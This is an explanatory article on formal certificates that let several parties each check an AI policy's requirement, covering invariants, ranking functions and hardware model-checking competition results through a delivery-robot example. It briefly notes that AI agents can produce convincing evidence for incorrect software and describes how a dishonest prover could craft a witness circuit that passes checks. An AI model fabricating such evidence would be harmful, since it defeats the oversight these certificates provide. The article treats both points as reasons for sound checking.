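# Checkable certificates that let each party verify its own requirement of an AI policy

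## What does each party receive, and what is it asked to check?

In computer science, a certificate is data that lets a simple program confirm a claim without repeating the work that established it. Engineers have used certificates to verify hardware and software for decades, but applying them to AI systems is newer. Certificates are appealing partly because one AI system often has to satisfy several people or organisations who have no particular reason to trust each other or the developer. For example, a robot that carries parcels along a corridor has to meet the different requirements of the people who live there, the customer waiting for the parcel and the company that insures the robot.

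Each of these people or organisations is a *party*. The *policy* is the AI system's fixed decision rule, which gives an action for every situation the system can tell apart. It may be a short table, a program or a trained neural network whose weights no longer change. The *model* (not a language model) is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. It lists the *states* they can be in and gives a rule for which state follows which. If the policy chooses an action in each state and the next state is then drawn at random, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

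A *requirement* is one party's constraint, written in a formal language precisely enough that the policy either meets it in the model or does not. The *prover* is whoever produces the certificate. The *checker* is the small program that reads the policy, the model, the requirement and the certificate, then accepts or rejects the certificate. Acceptance means that the requirement holds in the model. No certificate shows whether the model resembles the real corridor. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a party to rely on an accepted certificate, including the checker and the model.

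Few, if any, large trials have had real stakeholders check certificates for the same AI system. Most of the evidence comes from hardware verification, the analysis of probabilistic systems, proof checking and cryptography, where there are usually only two parties, a supplier and a recipient.

### Hard to find, easy to check

One way to show that 8,051 is not prime is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 22 primes all fail, and the next, 83, goes in 97 times. Someone who receives the pair (83, 97) can check the claim with one multiplication. It doesn't matter how the sender found the pair, because a wrong pair fails the multiplication. For numbers of many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a way for ordinary computers to find the factors in reasonable time, but the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

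The claim that 8,053 *is* prime is harder to certify, because it covers every possible divisor and there is no pair of factors to show. Requirements on AI policies tend to be like this. "The robot never runs flat in the corridor" covers every state the robot can get into, so a useful certificate has to break the claim into pieces that a program can check one at a time.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard account of the general theory behind such certificates. An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y*, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made *y* wrong. A certifying program also returns a witness *w*, and a checker accepts (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is the right answer for *x*.

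The first example asks whether every point in a network of points and lines can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. The certifying version supports a "yes" with a colouring, and the checker goes through the lines one by one. It supports a "no" with a closed loop that contains an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate along the loop, so an odd loop would force some point to be both red and green. A network of 50 points has 2⁵⁰ possible colourings, and a single odd loop rules them all out. A party that requires something never to happen needs a similarly short certificate that covers every case.

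The user has to see why an odd loop makes the colouring impossible, but does not have to know how the program found the loop, or the deeper theorem that every network without such a colouring contains an odd loop. McConnell and colleagues stress that the checker must be simple and that the user must also find it easy to understand why the witness proves the answer. For parties without mathematical training, the second condition may well be harder to meet.

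A party learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. A rejection means that either the answer or the witness is wrong, and the party cannot tell which, so it learns only that nobody has yet proved that the policy meets its requirement. McConnell and colleagues count more than a hundred known certifying algorithms. They also show that any deterministic program can produce witnesses, in a weak sense and with no substantial loss of speed, if there is a formal proof that the program is correct. They call this construction artificial. The difficulty is finding natural witnesses, which they describe as an art that is still developing.

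### From foreign code to AI policies

An application may supply a small piece of untrusted code to run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can damage everything else. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a method in which the kernel publishes its safety rules and the application supplies a formal proof that its code obeys them. The paper tests this on packet filters, short programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. The kernel checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran with no further safety checks and were faster than filters written with the established methods.

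The following year, Necula set out the scheme in general form in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The recipient of the code publishes what he called a safety policy, which corresponds to a requirement, not a decision rule. The supplier compiles the program and proves that it complies. The recipient uses the code it received to work out the logical formula that must be true for the code to be safe, and checks that the enclosed proof establishes that formula. Because the recipient works out the formula itself, the supplier can't substitute a proof of something easier. If anyone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check fails, except in the few cases where the altered code is also safe.

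The recipient has to trust its implementation of one short checking algorithm and the soundness of its own rules. Necula contrasted this with cryptographic signatures, which establish who wrote a program, and pointed out that trusted people also make mistakes and some act maliciously. The weak point was producing the proofs, because he thought his method was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that would emit a proof together with the code.

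Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) applied the division of labour to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what the system may and may not bring about, and a verifier must supply an "auditable proof certificate" showing that the system meets the specification within the world model. They grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, up to level 9, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. A proof that failure is impossible counts as a bound of zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. For formal proofs they consider level 9 sufficient, because people can inspect the checker, which needs only a few hundred lines of code, instead of the proof.

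Dalrymple and colleagues argue that certificates help stakeholders coordinate, since each can confirm that a solution meets specifications open to all of them while trusting the others very little. They point to nuclear treaties, some of which states could ratify because they could verify each other's conduct. This is an argument by analogy in a position paper whose worked examples are proposals. The paper's definition of a guarantee is also broader than a certificate in the strict sense. It includes estimates that become accurate only as computing time grows, which a party cannot check once and for all.

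Since then, the prover has increasingly been an AI system. The second version of the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), plans a toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artefacts. It still treats how to produce proof certificates for more types of system as a research question. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote verified checkers for the certificates of three families of automated logic solvers. Such care is needed because agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can produce correct software. A checker's result doesn't depend on who produced the proof, so it is useful even when nobody can vouch for the AI's motives or competence.

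Some recent proposals certify single actions. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) suggests that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to an action it proposes, such as approving an invoice, to show that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The receiving system checks the proof without trusting the agent or re-running its computation. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a gate between the agent and its tools lets a call through only with a correct proof, and returns the reason for any refusal to the agent. Both schemes check an action when the agent proposes it. A certificate for a policy covers every situation in the model before the system starts work, so it can also cover what the policy does over a long run.

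### One verifier for all, or one certificate each

Suppose a developer has a policy and three parties each have one requirement for it. The familiar arrangement is to appoint a verifier whom all three trust. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes verification in similar terms, as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about AI systems. The verifier collects the requirements, runs its tools and gives each party the verdict that the policy satisfies every requirement. To rely on that verdict, a party has to believe that the verifier is honest and competent, that its tools have no serious bugs, and that it correctly translated the party's requirement into formal language. Parties who distrust each other also have to agree on the same verifier, and a fault in its tools can mislead all of them at once.

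Each party receives the policy, the model, its own requirement in formal language, and a certificate for that requirement. It runs a checker, which it can write itself or get from someone it chooses. It does not need to trust the prover, which may be the developer, a contractor or an AI system. Nor does it need to study the other parties' requirements. It must read its own requirement and the model closely enough to confirm that they match what it meant, or pay its own expert to do so. It must also trust the checker and the computer that runs it.

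The two arrangements can coexist. If a central verifier publishes certificates along with its verdicts, any party can check the certificates or simply rely on the verdicts. In both arrangements, a certificate proves the formal claim but does not show that the claim was wisely chosen, as Gabbay says of his own scheme.

A certificate also does not settle a conflict between parties. If two requirements contradict each other, no policy meets both, so an honest prover will have no certificate for at least one of them. Certificates become useful once the parties have requirements that a single policy can satisfy. A 2024 funding notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, invited research for the Safeguarded AI programme on bargaining methods for "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences".

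### A robot with three parties

For example, the delivery robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with its dock in cell 0 and the customer in cell 4. Its policy is to drive to the customer, drive back to the dock and start again. The battery holds 8 units, and each move uses 1. The battery refills to 8 in the same step that the robot reaches the dock, and a robot with an empty battery stands still. A round trip takes eight moves, so it uses the full charge.

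A narrow doorway connects cells 2 and 3. Each time the robot goes through, in either direction, it bumps the frame with probability 0.02. The bump goes into a log and does not stop the robot.

Each state of the model consists of the robot's position, direction and battery level. The robot can only be outbound at the dock and inbound at the customer, but it can head either way in the three cells between them, which gives 8 combinations of position and direction. With 9 battery levels, from 0 to 8, the model has 72 states. The robot starts at the dock, outbound, with a full battery. Many of the 72 states, such as cell 1, outbound, with 2 units left, never occur on a normal trip.

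| Party | Requirement | What it means in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The robot is never flat away from the dock. | The robot never enters a state with battery 0 and a position other than cell 0. Seven of the 72 states are forbidden. |
| Customer | A delivery always comes eventually. | From every state that the robot enters, it later arrives at cell 4. |
| Insurer | The chance of a logged bump per round trip is at most 5%. | Between leaving the dock and returning to it, the probability of one bump or more is at most 0.05. |

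This robot has only 72 states, so a patient reader could trace its movements by hand, and finding the proofs is not difficult. The task quickly gets harder as the number of states grows. Adding twenty independent on/off sensors would increase the number of states to about 75 million.

The three requirements need different certificates because different evidence would show that the policy breaks them. One run that leaves the robot flat in cell 2 is enough to refute the resident's requirement. No finite run can refute the customer's, because a delivery may still come later; only a run that goes on forever without one violates it. No single run can refute the insurer's, because it limits how often bumps occur rather than forbidding them. The resident therefore receives a set of states, the customer a number for each state, and the insurer a probability bound for each state. The checker can verify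 each certificate by going through the model one state at a time.

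## What proves that something never happens?

The resident requires that the robot never go flat away from the dock, and so needs a certificate that covers runs of every length. A single set of states that the robot never leaves can do this.

Such a set is an *inductive invariant*. It passes three checks:

1. The start lies inside the set.
2. No step leads from a state inside the set to a state outside it.
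3. No state inside the set is forbidden.

The robot starts inside the set, and any step it takes from inside the set keeps it there, so it never leaves. The set contains no forbidden states, so the robot never breaks the requirement. The checker examines only single steps and needs no record of any run.

This proof does not use probabilities. Bumps do not change where the robot goes, so each of the 72 states has exactly one successor. In a model where a state has several possible successors, the second check must hold for all of them, however unlikely.

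### The requirement alone is not enough

The obvious candidate, the requirement's full set of 65 allowed states, fails the second check, although it contains the start and no forbidden states. For example, the requirement allows the robot to be in cell 2, returning, with 1 unit of battery, because the battery is not empty. One move later the robot is in cell 1 with 0 units, which is forbidden.

The real robot never gets into cell 2 with 1 unit left, but the checker still tests that state because it tests every state in the proposed set, not only those the robot reaches. Seven of the 65 allowed states, including this one, have a forbidden successor. Engineers call such a state a counterexample to induction, and the certificate has to add a fact that excludes it.

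For the robot, one fact about the battery is enough. Call it lemma L:

- When the robot is outbound, battery = 8 − position.
- When the robot is returning, battery = position.

Eight of the 72 states satisfy L. They are the dock with 8 units; cells 1, 2 and 3 outbound with 7, 6 and 5; the customer's cell with 4; and cells 3, 2 and 1 returning with 3, 2 and 1. The start is the dock with 8 units, so L passes the first check. None of the eight states has an empty battery, so L passes the third. The second check covers four kinds of step.

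| Step | Before | After | Why L still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound from cell 0, 1 or 2 | Cell p, battery 8 − p | Cell p + 1, battery 7 − p | 7 − p = 8 − (p + 1) |
| Turning at the customer | Cell 3, outbound, battery 5 | Cell 4, returning, battery 4 | Battery equals position |
| Returning from cell 4, 3 or 2 | Cell p, battery p | Cell p − 1, battery p − 1 | Battery equals position |
| Docking | Cell 1, returning, battery 1 | Cell 0, outbound, battery 8 | 8 = 8 − 0 |

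L is also easy to understand: a returning robot has exactly as many units left as it has cells to go.

Other lemmas would also work. If "equals" becomes "is at least" in both lines of L, 36 states satisfy the new version, and it passes all three checks by the same arithmetic. The robot never visits 28 of those states, but an invariant may include states that never occur, as long as no step leads out of it and nothing in it is forbidden.

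A wrong lemma fails even when the robot is safe. If the prover had written "returning: battery = position + 1", the turning step would break it, because the robot reaches the customer with 4 units, not 5. If the robot is unsafe, every lemma fails. With a battery of 7 units, for example, the robot would go flat in cell 1 on its way back, after seven moves, so any set that contains the start and is never left would also contain that forbidden state. An honest prover would instead hand over the seven moves, which the resident's program could replay.

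### The three checks as SAT queries

A program can check 72 states one by one, but some models have too many states to list. The usual solution is to turn each check into a SAT query, a test of whether a Boolean formula can be made true. Eight bits can describe the robot's state: three for the cell, one for the direction and four for the battery. In the table below, *s* and *t* each stand for eight such bits, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Step(*s*, *t*) is true when the robot, following its policy, goes from *s* to *t*.

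| Check | Formula that a counterexample would make true |
|---|---|
| The start lies inside | Start(*s*) ∧ ¬L(*s*) |
| No step leads out | L(*s*) ∧ Step(*s*, *t*) ∧ ¬L(*t*) |
| Nothing inside is forbidden | L(*s*) ∧ Forbidden(*s*) |

The checker gives the three formulas to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values for the bits that make a formula true or reports that there are none. If all three are unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists, so L is an inductive invariant. If the checker used the bare requirement instead of L, the solver would find that the middle formula can be true, for example when *s* is cell 2, returning, battery 1.

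Hardware engineers meet the same difficulty. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) compares two versions of a small circuit that should always give the same output. The original combines three inputs, stores the result in one memory bit, then passes it to a second bit, the output. The revised version stores the three inputs first and combines them later. The claim that the outputs always agree is true but not inductive. It doesn't exclude a state where the original's first bit is 0 while all three stored inputs are 1, from which the outputs would later differ. If the prover adds the claim that the first bit is always 1 exactly when all three stored inputs are 1, the two claims together are inductive.

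Seufert and Scholl note that, for claims like this one, checking a proposed invariant is coNP-complete, as hard as comparing two circuits without memory. Deciding from scratch whether two circuits with memory are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder. So a certificate makes the task easier, although a single SAT query can still be slow.

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, is a widely used method for finding invariants through a long series of small SAT queries. As Seufert and Scholl describe it, the program keeps a sequence of sets, where set *i* contains every state the system can reach within *i* steps and possibly some it cannot. The program picks a bad state and checks whether any state in the preceding set can step into it. If the solver finds such a predecessor, the program tries to exclude it in the same way, one set earlier. A chain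 of predecessors that leads back to the start is a real counterexample. If the solver finds no predecessor, the program removes the bad state, along with as many similar states as it can.

For the robot, the longest such chain begins at cell 1, returning, with an empty battery. Going backwards, it passes through cell 2 with 1 unit, cell 3 with 2 and so on, and reaches the dock with 7 units after seven steps. The chain ends there because docking always fills the battery to 8, so no step leads to that state. The fact that the battery is 8 at the dock therefore excludes the whole chain, step by step. When two neighbouring sets in the sequence become equal, no step leads out of them, and the program has its invariant.

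### Witness circuits

Since 2007, researchers have used the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC) to compare model checkers, programs that try to decide whether a circuit can ever reach a bad state. In 2024 the organisers made certificates compulsory for the first time. A program that answered "unsafe" had to supply a run that ends in a bad state, and one that answered "safe" had to supply a *witness circuit*.

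A circuit here consists of inputs, latches and AND-gates. A latch is a memory bit with a starting value and a rule for its next value. The robot would need eight latches for its state, and gates that compute the next position and battery level. Those gates would include the policy.

An invariant alone is often not enough as a certificate, because a model checker usually simplifies the circuit before it searches. The invariant it finds then fits the simplified circuit rather than the one the party knows. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a solution for phase abstraction, one of the most common simplifications. The method constructs a second circuit with its own invariant, and a checker relates that circuit to the original. The Hardware Model Checking Competition uses an extended version of the paper's certificate format, described in full in *Introducing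 Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

In this definition, the model has a start condition R, a step condition F, a set P of good states and a constraint C, an assumption that holds in every state. The witness has its own versions, R′, F′, P′ and C′. The two circuits share a set of latches, K, and R{K} and F{K} cover only these shared latches. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the states before and after a step.

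| Check | Formula that must always hold | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | R{K} ∧ C ⇒ R′{K} ∧ C′ | Every start of the model matches a start of the witness. |
| Transition | F{K} ∧ C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C′₀ ⇒ F′{K} ∧ C′₁ | Every step of the model matches a step of the witness. |
| Property | C ∧ C′ ⇒ (P′ ⇒ P) | Wherever P′ holds, the state is good. |
| Base | R′ ∧ C′ ⇒ P′ | P′ holds at every start of the witness. |
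| Step | P′₀ ∧ F′ ∧ C′₀ ∧ C′₁ ⇒ P′₁ | No step of the witness leads out of P′. |

Each row is one SAT query on the negation of its formula. For the resident, the prover can use the robot's own circuit as the witness, with L as P′. Reset and Transition then hold trivially, and Base, Step and Property are the three checks of an inductive invariant.

When the witness differs from the model, the proof goes by contradiction. Suppose the model had a run ending in a bad state. Reset and Transition guarantee that this run can be copied into the witness state by state, and Property guarantees that the copy ends in a state where P′ fails. Base and Step together make that impossible, so the model has no such run.

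The copying works only if the witness's extra latches can have starting values. A dishonest prover could add a latch whose starting value is the opposite of itself. The witness would then have no starting state, so Base could not fail. If P′ were also never true, Property and Step could not fail either. If the two circuits shared no latches, Reset and Transition would hold because there would be nothing to compare. All five checks would then succeed, even for a robot that goes flat on every trip. The checker therefore also tests that the starting values do not depend on each other in a circle, a condition that Froleyks and colleagues call *stratified*. This test uses only the structure of the circuit and takes polynomial time.

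In early versions of the format, the witness had to contain the whole model. It can now omit parts, because Reset and Transition compare only the shared latches. If the robot carries the twenty extra on/off sensors, and they affect neither the battery nor the movement, the resident's witness can omit them and keep the original eight latches. L stays the same, although about 8.4 million states of the larger model satisfy it. If one sensor made the battery drain faster, the Transition check would fail until the witness included that sensor.

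### The 2024 competition

Froleyks and colleagues studied how compulsory certificates affected the competition. The benchmarks were 319 circuits, including 250 new ones submitted by three groups. The organisers drew the other 69 at random from the 2019 and 2020 competitions. Nine model checkers took part, up from three in the previous edition. Each had one hour per circuit on a 16-core machine with a memory limit of 120 GB. Certifaiger, which checked the certificates, had up to ten hours for each one.

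The certificates were small, averaging 1.74 times the size of the model (geometric mean), counted in inputs, latches and gates. More than 80% were less than twice as large as the model. Averages for individual programs ranged from 1.22 for pavy, which often produced certificates smaller than the model, to 2.62 for supercar. Size was a poor guide to checking time. The largest certificate had over 7 million gates for a model with fewer than 2,000, yet Certifaiger checked it within 900 seconds, 30% faster than the model checker had found it.

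Checking the certificates of the winner, ric3, added 34% to the time it had spent on the 248 circuits it solved. For the other programs, checking added between 2% and 66%. These percentages leave out circuits that a program failed to solve. According to the results page of HWMCC (2024), checking all 248 of ric3's answers took about four hours, an average of roughly a minute each. A handful of certificates took far longer, but none reached the ten-hour limit.

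The nine programs produced 1,536 certificates, and 44 were wrong. Of these, 23 were runs that should have ended in a bad state and did not. Eight of those runs came from supercar for circuits that other programs had proved safe, so a user who trusted supercar would have looked for a fault that did not exist. The other 21 wrong certificates were witness circuits that failed one of the checks. The totals on the results page add up to 1,083 answers of "safe", so about 2% of the proofs of safety failed. Some of the 21 answers may still have been right, but the competition counted them all as unsolved.

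Before the competition, the organisers tested the programs on large numbers of randomly generated circuits, and at first every program produced invalid certificates. The developers fixed most of the bugs using small failing examples that the organisers sent back. This may be the most useful finding for parties who would otherwise rely on one verifier's verdict, because specialists wrote these tools and the tools still made mistakes that only a checker caught.

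Froleyks and colleagues also tested whether producing certificates makes a program solve fewer problems. They compared ric3 with abc, which had dominated the competition for years but could not enter in 2024 because it cannot produce certificates. On the 324 circuits of the 2020 competition, ric3 solved 297 and abc solved 261. On the 2024 circuits, ric3 solved 243 and abc solved 227, on slower machines than the competition used. When ric3 had to solve each circuit and have its certificate checked within the same hour, it solved one fewer circuit in each set. However, the version of abc dated from 2020, so ric3 drew on four more years of research. The result is strong evidence that a tool can produce certificates and still be among the best, but it does not measure how much better ric3 would do without them. Participants told the organisers that writing a correct model checker took much more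 work than adding certificates to it.

Froleyks and colleagues include people who designed the format and ran the competition, although the results are public and anyone can rerun the checker. A larger caveat for AI systems is that their paper lists no AI policies among the circuits, which include processor cores, pairs of circuits that should behave identically and software translated into hardware. A policy that is a short table becomes a few gates, and the format applies to it unchanged. For a large neural network, the SAT queries would have to contain all of the network's arithmetic, and the figures above are a poor guide to how long that would take.

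### Several requirements on one model

Some of the benchmarks share a model and differ only in the property to prove. At HWMCC in 2024, and again under the rules of HWMCC (2025), the organisers split any design with several safety properties into separate benchmarks with one property each. Each benchmark then gets its own certificate, much as the resident and a second party with a "never" requirement would each get one. Froleyks and colleagues mention two families of 52 and 13 benchmarks that include such cases. This is the closest large-scale evidence for giving each party its own certificate, but a single design team usually wants all the properties to hold, and nobody in the competition has a reason to distrust the others.

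In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Certifying constraints from hardware designs*, Beekman (2026) timed this arrangement on five designs from the competition. For each property, the tool ran rIC3 to find a proof and then Certifaiger to check it. Seven properties of the processor core picorv32 took 2.7 seconds in total, ten properties of the design mentor took 11 seconds, and eight properties of zipcpu took 45 seconds. Separate certificates took little time, but rIC3 solves these designs easily, and the times come from one personal computer. Beekman also let the tool assume properties it had already proved. Assuming one of them cut the time for zipcpu by about a third, while assuming several slowed the tool on four of the five designs.

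### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports on the next edition, which used 330 circuits after the organisers removed those that every participant solved within ten seconds. The latest version of ric3 solved 274, and all 274 passed the check. Together, the programs produced 992 witness circuits, of which 9 were wrong. Two checks exceeded the time limit, which was again ten hours.

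Checking all the bit-level entries took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours of solving, though the solving time includes many runs that ended without an answer. The organisers also entered an older version of abc outside the ranking. It found 167 circuits safe, but none of those answers counted because they had no certificates. The share of safety proofs that were faulty was about half that of 2024, but the circuits and most of the programs had changed, so comparing the two editions does not establish a trend.

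In the competition's tracks where a model describes whole numbers and arrays instead of single bits, a program still has to back up only a verdict of "unsafe", so it can answer "safe" without a certificate. Preiner and colleagues announced that safety certificates will become compulsory in those tracks too, but gave no date for the next competition. The conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design hosted the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the contents list of its 2026 proceedings, *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026), has no competition report.

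*Certificate-Aware Property-Directed Reachability* (Ferdowsi and Kovacs, 2026), presented at the same 2026 conference, describes a version of IC3 designed to produce small, quickly checked certificates as well as fast answers. A ranking program, fitted beforehand on separate examples, chooses which candidate facts IC3 tries first. The ranking cannot make a false proof pass, because IC3 still tests every fact with a SAT query and an independent checker must accept the result. On the 2024 benchmarks, the new version solved six more circuits than the same program without ranking, and median checking time was 49% lower, though the two medians cover slightly different sets of solved circuits. When Ferdowsi and Kovacs applied the same clean-up tool to both versions' certificates for the same circuits, checking time was still 38.5% lower with ranking.

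Seufert and Scholl extended certificates to a simplification that earlier formats did not cover, in which the prover moves memory bits from one side of a gate to the other before searching. Their method converts the resulting proof into a certificate for the original circuit. On a selection of open designs that engineers had optimised in this way, it did far better than rIC3's full set of methods and was competitive with abc's equivalence checker, which produces no certificates.

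The 2025 competition also brought back a track for requirements that something must eventually happen. In that track, a program had to supply evidence only when it reported that the requirement fails. The winner, nuXmv, reported that the requirement holds for 113 circuits, and the organisers accepted those answers without proof.

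## What proves that something eventually happens?

The robot could meet the resident's requirement by never moving. If it stood at the dock forever with a full battery, the set containing only that state would pass all three checks of an inductive invariant, but the customer would never get a parcel. An invariant limits where the robot can be, but it does not show that the robot ever reaches a particular place. Engineers who verify processor memory systems want "eventually" proofs partly because a model that locks up by mistake can satisfy its "never" requirements by doing nothing.

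The usual certificate therefore adds a *ranking function*, which gives each state a number, its rank. The rank must fall at every step until the event happens, and it must not be able to fall for ever. Whole numbers from 0 upwards guarantee that it can't, whereas fractions could keep halving without end (8, 4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on). With whole numbers, at most eight steps can pass without the event from a state with rank 8.

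### The customer's certificate

For the customer, the event is a delivery, a step in which the robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4. The prover supplies this ranking function, V:

- When the robot is outbound, V = 4 − position.
- When the robot is returning, V = 4 + position.

V is the number of moves left until the next delivery. It is 4 at the dock, then 3, 2 and 1 on the way out. It rises to 8 on delivery and falls to 5 when the robot is back in cell 1.

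| Step | V before | V after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound from cell 0, 1 or 2 | 4 − p | 3 − p | Falls by 1 |
| Delivery, from cell 3 to cell 4 | 1 | 8 | May rise, because the event has happened |
| Returning from cell 4, 3 or 2 | 4 + p | 3 + p | Falls by 1 |
| Docking, from cell 1 to cell 0 | 5 | 4 | Falls by 1 |
| Flat robot standing still | V | V | Does not fall, so the check fails |

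The last row applies to the 8 of 72 states where the battery is empty, one for each combination of position and direction. The real robot never enters them, but the checker would reject the certificate if it tested V on all 72 states. The check succeeds only on states where the battery holds at least 1 unit.

This fact follows from Lemma L, which the resident's certificate already uses. The claim "the battery holds at least 1 unit" is not enough by itself, because a step can lead from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't. The same is true of the resident's requirement by itself.

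The customer's certificate consists of L and V. The checker tests that the start satisfies L and that no step leads out of L, exactly as it does for the resident. It then asks a SAT solver whether this formula can be made true:

L(*s*) ∧ Step(*s*, *t*) ∧ ¬Delivery(*s*, *t*) ∧ V(*t*) ≥ V(*s*)

A solution would be a step from a state in L that neither brings a delivery nor lowers V. No such step exists, so the customer can accept.

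The wording of the event matters. If the customer had written "the robot is at cell 4" instead of "the robot arrives at cell 4", a robot whose battery died at the customer's door would satisfy the requirement forever, even though the customer would get only one parcel.

This certificate also proves a limit on the wait, which the customer didn't ask for. Since V is between 1 and 8 on the states in L, the next delivery comes on the eighth move at the latest. "Eventually" alone would allow a wait of a year, so a customer who cares about the waiting time should probably ask for a limit, such as "never more than seven moves in a row without a delivery". The prover can certify this "never" requirement with an invariant if the model counts the moves since the last delivery.

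If the requirement is false, the prover can give the customer a counterexample to check. A run without deliveries goes on forever, but in a model with finitely many states, at least one such run ends in a loop, so the prover only has to write down the steps leading to the loop and the loop itself. For the robot with a 7-unit battery, seven moves leave it in cell 1 with a flat battery, and the loop is the robot standing still there. The customer's program replays the moves and confirms that the next step leads back to the same state.

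V must fall for every possible successor. If the doorway could jam at random, it would jam every time in one possible run. That run has probability zero, but no ranking function of this kind would pass because of it. Certificates for probabilistic requirements avoid this problem by requiring the rank to fall only on average.

### Requirements with more than one part

Many requirements mix "never" and "eventually". The customer might ask that the robot, once it sets off, does not dock again until it has delivered. A run that docks too early violates this, and so does an endless run that never delivers. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for such requirements, adds four main operators to ordinary logic: "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In LTL, the customer's original requirement becomes "always eventually a delivery". Every requirement about single runs, including any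 written in LTL, can be split into a "never" part and an "eventually" part.

One general method handles all of them. A program translates the opposite of the requirement into a small machine called a Büchi automaton, which reads a run of the system step by step. Some of the automaton's states are accepting states, which the rest of this section calls alarm states. The run violates the requirement exactly when the automaton can pass through alarm states infinitely often, so a certificate has to rule that out.

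The customer's automaton needs only two states, "watching" and "alarm". From watching, it can stay there on any move, or switch to alarm on a move without a delivery. In alarm, it can continue only while no delivery comes. A delivery leaves it with no possible step, which ends that attempt to find a violation. If the robot stopped delivering, the automaton could switch to alarm after the last delivery and stay there for ever.

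The checker then treats the system and the automaton as one larger system, in which every state pairs a system state with an automaton state. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) defines the certificate as an invariant and a ranking function that meet four conditions.

| Condition | Customer's case |
|---|---|
| Every starting pair lies in the invariant. | The robot starts in L and the automaton starts in "watching". |
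| No joint step leads out of the invariant. | No move leads out of L, whatever the automaton does. |
| The rank never rises on a joint step from inside the invariant. | The rank is 8 while the automaton is watching and V while it is in the alarm state, and V is never more than 8. |
| The rank falls on every joint step from an alarm state inside the invariant. | In the alarm state the robot can only make moves without a delivery, and each of them lowers V by 1. |

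A whole number that never rises can fall only finitely often, so the automaton passes through alarm states only finitely often, and no run violates the requirement. For a pure "never" requirement, the rank is hardly needed. The resident's automaton would enter the alarm state permanently once the robot's battery was flat away from the dock, and the invariant excludes that combination of robot state and automaton state.

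The automaton adds a source of error, because if the prover's translation program has a bug, the certificate may be a valid proof of a different requirement. The customer should therefore build the automaton from its own requirement, or have someone it trusts do so, just as the recipient in Necula's scheme computes its own safety formula.

### Turning "eventually" into "never"

Tools for finding invariants are much more mature than tools for finding ranking functions, so researchers have looked for ways to use them on "eventually" requirements. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) describes a translation that lets any program for checking "never" requirements check "eventually" requirements too. ("Liveness" means "eventually" requirements, and "safety" means "never" requirements.) The translated system can save a copy of its current state at any moment,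 and it records whether a delivery has happened since. A state is bad if it equals the saved copy and no delivery has happened since the save, because the robot could then repeat that loop forever. The translation roughly doubles the number of memory bits, from 8 to about 18 for the robot, and the larger system can be much slower to check.

k-liveness is a method that counts alarms instead. In a finite system that meets the requirement, there is some number k that the count of alarms in any run never exceeds. The program tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each time asks an ordinary tool whether the count can go above k. For the robot, the attempts from 0 to 6 fail and 7 succeeds, since the automaton can be in the alarm state at most seven times before a delivery stops it.

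Both methods give the party an invariant and no separate ranking function, but for the robot the ranking function V appears in the invariant. After the translation by Biere and colleagues, one invariant that works is L together with the condition that V is lower than in the saved state if no delivery has happened since. With k-liveness, one that works is L together with the condition that the number of alarms so far is at most 8 − V.

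The party also has to check which system the invariant describes. Kuismin and Heljanko (2013), in *Increasing Confidence in Liveness Model Checking Results with Proofs*, used a variant of the 2002 translation and produced proofs for the translated system, so the party also has to trust the translation program or run its own.

### Proofs about the original system

Griggio, Roveri and Tonetta (2021) avoided this problem by expressing k-liveness as a rule of logic, so that the proof covers the original system and any LTL requirement. Producing the proofs added negligible work for the model checker, but no theorem prover checked them. In *A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification*, Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues (2025) used the theorem prover PVS for the checking, but only for "never" requirements. PVS proved 166 of 189 runs on 105 problems within the time limit.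 They left liveness to future work.

*Certifying rlive* (Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) then extended the approach to "eventually" requirements. The rlive algorithm, from *Avoiding the Shoals* (Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024), searches for a run that reaches one alarm after another. If the search returns to an alarm state already on its current path, it has found a loop, and the requirement fails. If it can't reach another alarm, the underlying tool returns an invariant called a *shoal*, a set of states from which only finitely many alarms can follow. The search avoids that set from then on. Once no alarm can lead outside the shoals, the requirement holds.

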